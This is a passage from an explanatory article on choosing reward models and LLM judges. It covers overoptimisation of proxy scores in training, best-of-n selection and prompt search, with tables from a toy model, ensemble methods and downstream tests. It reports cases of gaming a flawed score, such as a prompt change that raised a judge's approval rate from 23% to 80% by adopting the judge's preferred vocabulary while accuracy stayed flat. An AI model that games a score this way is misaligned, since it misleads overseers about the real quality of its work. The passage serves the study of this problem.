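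The explanations give the search a direction that a bare score can't. Other methods select candidates differently. *GEPA* (2025) keeps a pool of Pareto-optimal prompts, meaning those that no other prompt beats in every respect, so it doesn't discard a prompt with one unusual strength too early. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, search over the judge model and other settings together with the prompt, and save money by measuring candidates cheaply before testing the promising ones more fully.

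Critique seems to matter more than the number of rubrics tried. *SPLICE* (2026) tuned a grading rubric for six judge models to match human ratings of answers on five criteria. The best of up to 15 rubrics sampled from a language model did worse than the original hand-written one, while a rubric developed through repeated critique and selection did better. The improved rubric included a "default high" rule, which may reflect these raters' habits more than the quality of the answers. The reported scores are on validation data, so they may be somewhat too high.

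Some differences between prompts may be only noise in the judge. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a language model graded 200 answers to medical questions with three wordings of the same rubric. Changing the wording changed no more grades than rerunning the original did. Agreement with the human grader was already 96.5%, which left little room for improvement, but rerunning the unchanged prompt is an easy control for any prompt search.

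Tests on held-out human labels are often very small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) added 20 human-graded examples to a judge's prompt and tested the judge on 10 others. Alignment, a measure of how close the judge's scores were to the human ones, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, so this gain is equivalent to about one of the 10 scores on each criterion moving half a point closer to the human score.

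*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a stricter design. A language model that saw no human labels rewrote the rubrics of three benchmarks to make them clearer, and five AI judges applied both versions. The researchers kept items from the same article or conversation together when they split the data into development and evaluation sets. They extracted the human labels for the evaluation items only after finalizing the rest of the study. The clearer rubrics increased the judges' agreement with each other but not their agreement with people. This result would have counted as progress in a search that used agreement between judges as its score.

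### One faulty score, three ways to exploit it

Developers can use the chosen reward model or judge to train a language model's weights, select among its outputs, or improve its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these uses in a model small enough that every result is exact. In this model, a system has five possible outputs, and two scores each overrate some of them.

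| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, and score B overrates the most common one, a. The average true reward at the start is 0.31.

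Wahi represents training by letting the probabilities change freely while penalising their KL divergence from the initial ones, and gradually weakening the penalty. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. The prompt is represented by a single adjustable parameter that shifts probability towards outputs near the start or the end of the list, up to a fixed limit. Real prompts are much less regular.

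| Method | Score A: best true reward | Score A: final true reward | Score B: final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting outputs | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Changing the prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With score A, selection helps at first because outputs better than a are easy to find. The true reward peaks at eight samples. With 100 samples, the rare outputs d and e appear often enough to lower the true reward to 0.29, and with 1,000 it is close to 0.10. Changing the prompt looks safe only because the dial stops early. Turning it 50% further would lower the true reward to 0.52. With score B, all three methods lower the true reward from the start, because the overrated output is already common. Taking the better of two samples lowers it to 0.18.

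The accuracy of the two scores depends on which pairs a developer tests. If every pair of different outputs is equally common in the test set, score A ranks 50% of pairs correctly and score B 60%. If the pairs come from the system's own initial outputs, the figures are 94% and 21%. Testing on those outputs would therefore have revealed the problem with score B but not the one with score A, even though strong selection on score A reduces the true reward to a third of its initial value.

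Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. People can read and undo a prompt change more easily than a change to trained weights, but a harmless-looking sentence in a prompt can still affect every later answer.

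### Fresh test sets

Scoring the chosen reward model on 3,000 new pairs removes the winner's curse from its reported accuracy, but it requires 3,000 more human comparisons. If developers use the result to choose between models, they need another 3,000. Better labels require even more comparisons, since several people have to judge each pair.

The proxy gap remains if the new labels come from the same process. Wahi notes that testing on new prompts with the same judge can reveal memorised cases but not a shortcut that works on every prompt. A test set made before training also contains few of the answers that training will produce. Developers can add answers from the current language model, but evidence that this helps is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that proxies with high accuracy on other answers but low accuracy on the language model's own answers worked poorly for training. In Wen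 and colleagues' tests, using the model's own answers made predictions of PPO results slightly better but predictions of best-of-n results worse.

### Several reward models together

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then scored each answer by the average of the five rewards, the lowest reward, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the five. Suppose one answer gets rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another gets 1.5 from all five models. The first answer scores higher under the average, 2.0 to 1.5. The second scores higher under the other two methods, 1.5 to 1.0 with the lowest reward and 1.5 to 0 with a penalty of half the variance.

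They tested these combinations with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. With a quarter of training labels wrong, all three improved the final best-of-n result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging still led to overoptimisation, while the other two combinations showed none with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. In PPO, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

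Five reward models take five times as much computation to train and run as one, but far less than pretraining a larger one. The method works when the models make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and different models may fit those errors differently. If people consistently prefer long answers, all five models will learn that preference and give similar rewards, so neither the lowest reward nor the variance will reveal the problem.

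Panels of AI judges have the same weakness, as the rubric study showed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also concludes that judges agreeing with each other doesn't mean they agree with people. It found that fine-tuning judges raised their accuracy but made their scores more than twice as spread out as human ones. The best remedy was to show the judge examples with human ratings each time it graded, and rescaling the scores afterwards couldn't replace this.

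### Selecting by downstream results

The most direct test is to use each reward model and measure the results. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares four reward models by training the same language model with each for 100 steps, using the same prompts, settings and number of generated answers. Any differences therefore come from the reward model or from chance in training. Comparing 50 candidates this way would take 50 training runs, or 150 with three seeds each. Short runs take less compute, but they favour reward models that produce quick improvement, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and they may end before overoptimisation begins.

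Best-of-n takes less compute because developers can generate the answers once and use every candidate reward model to pick from them, as Malik and colleagues did. This test works well if developers intend to use the reward model for best-of-n. It can't detect low reward variance because it ignores the distance between rewards, and it may miss a mismatch between the reward model and the language model that matters only in training.

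Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, propose to predict the outcome of training instead. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible language model for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀ exp(r / β)

where π₀ is its original probability. Suppose a developer has already trained models π₁ and π₂ on rewards r₁ and r₂, and the new reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Substituting this into the formula gives

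log π = log π₀ + w₁(log π₁ − log π₀) + w₂(log π₂ − log π₀) + constant

The developer can then estimate the weights from the rewards of sample answers and approximate the new model without training it. The prediction is less reliable if the new reward isn't close to such a combination. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, so it can't show that training on a reward with low variance would take too long.

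Developers still have to judge the trained model's answers, however they obtain the model. If they use a learned judge, its errors affect which model they select. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, when the writer with the verdict-only judge reached its highest rating from the reference judge, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Human readers would notice this quickly, but asking them to compare every candidate's results would add a large labelling cost to the training runs.
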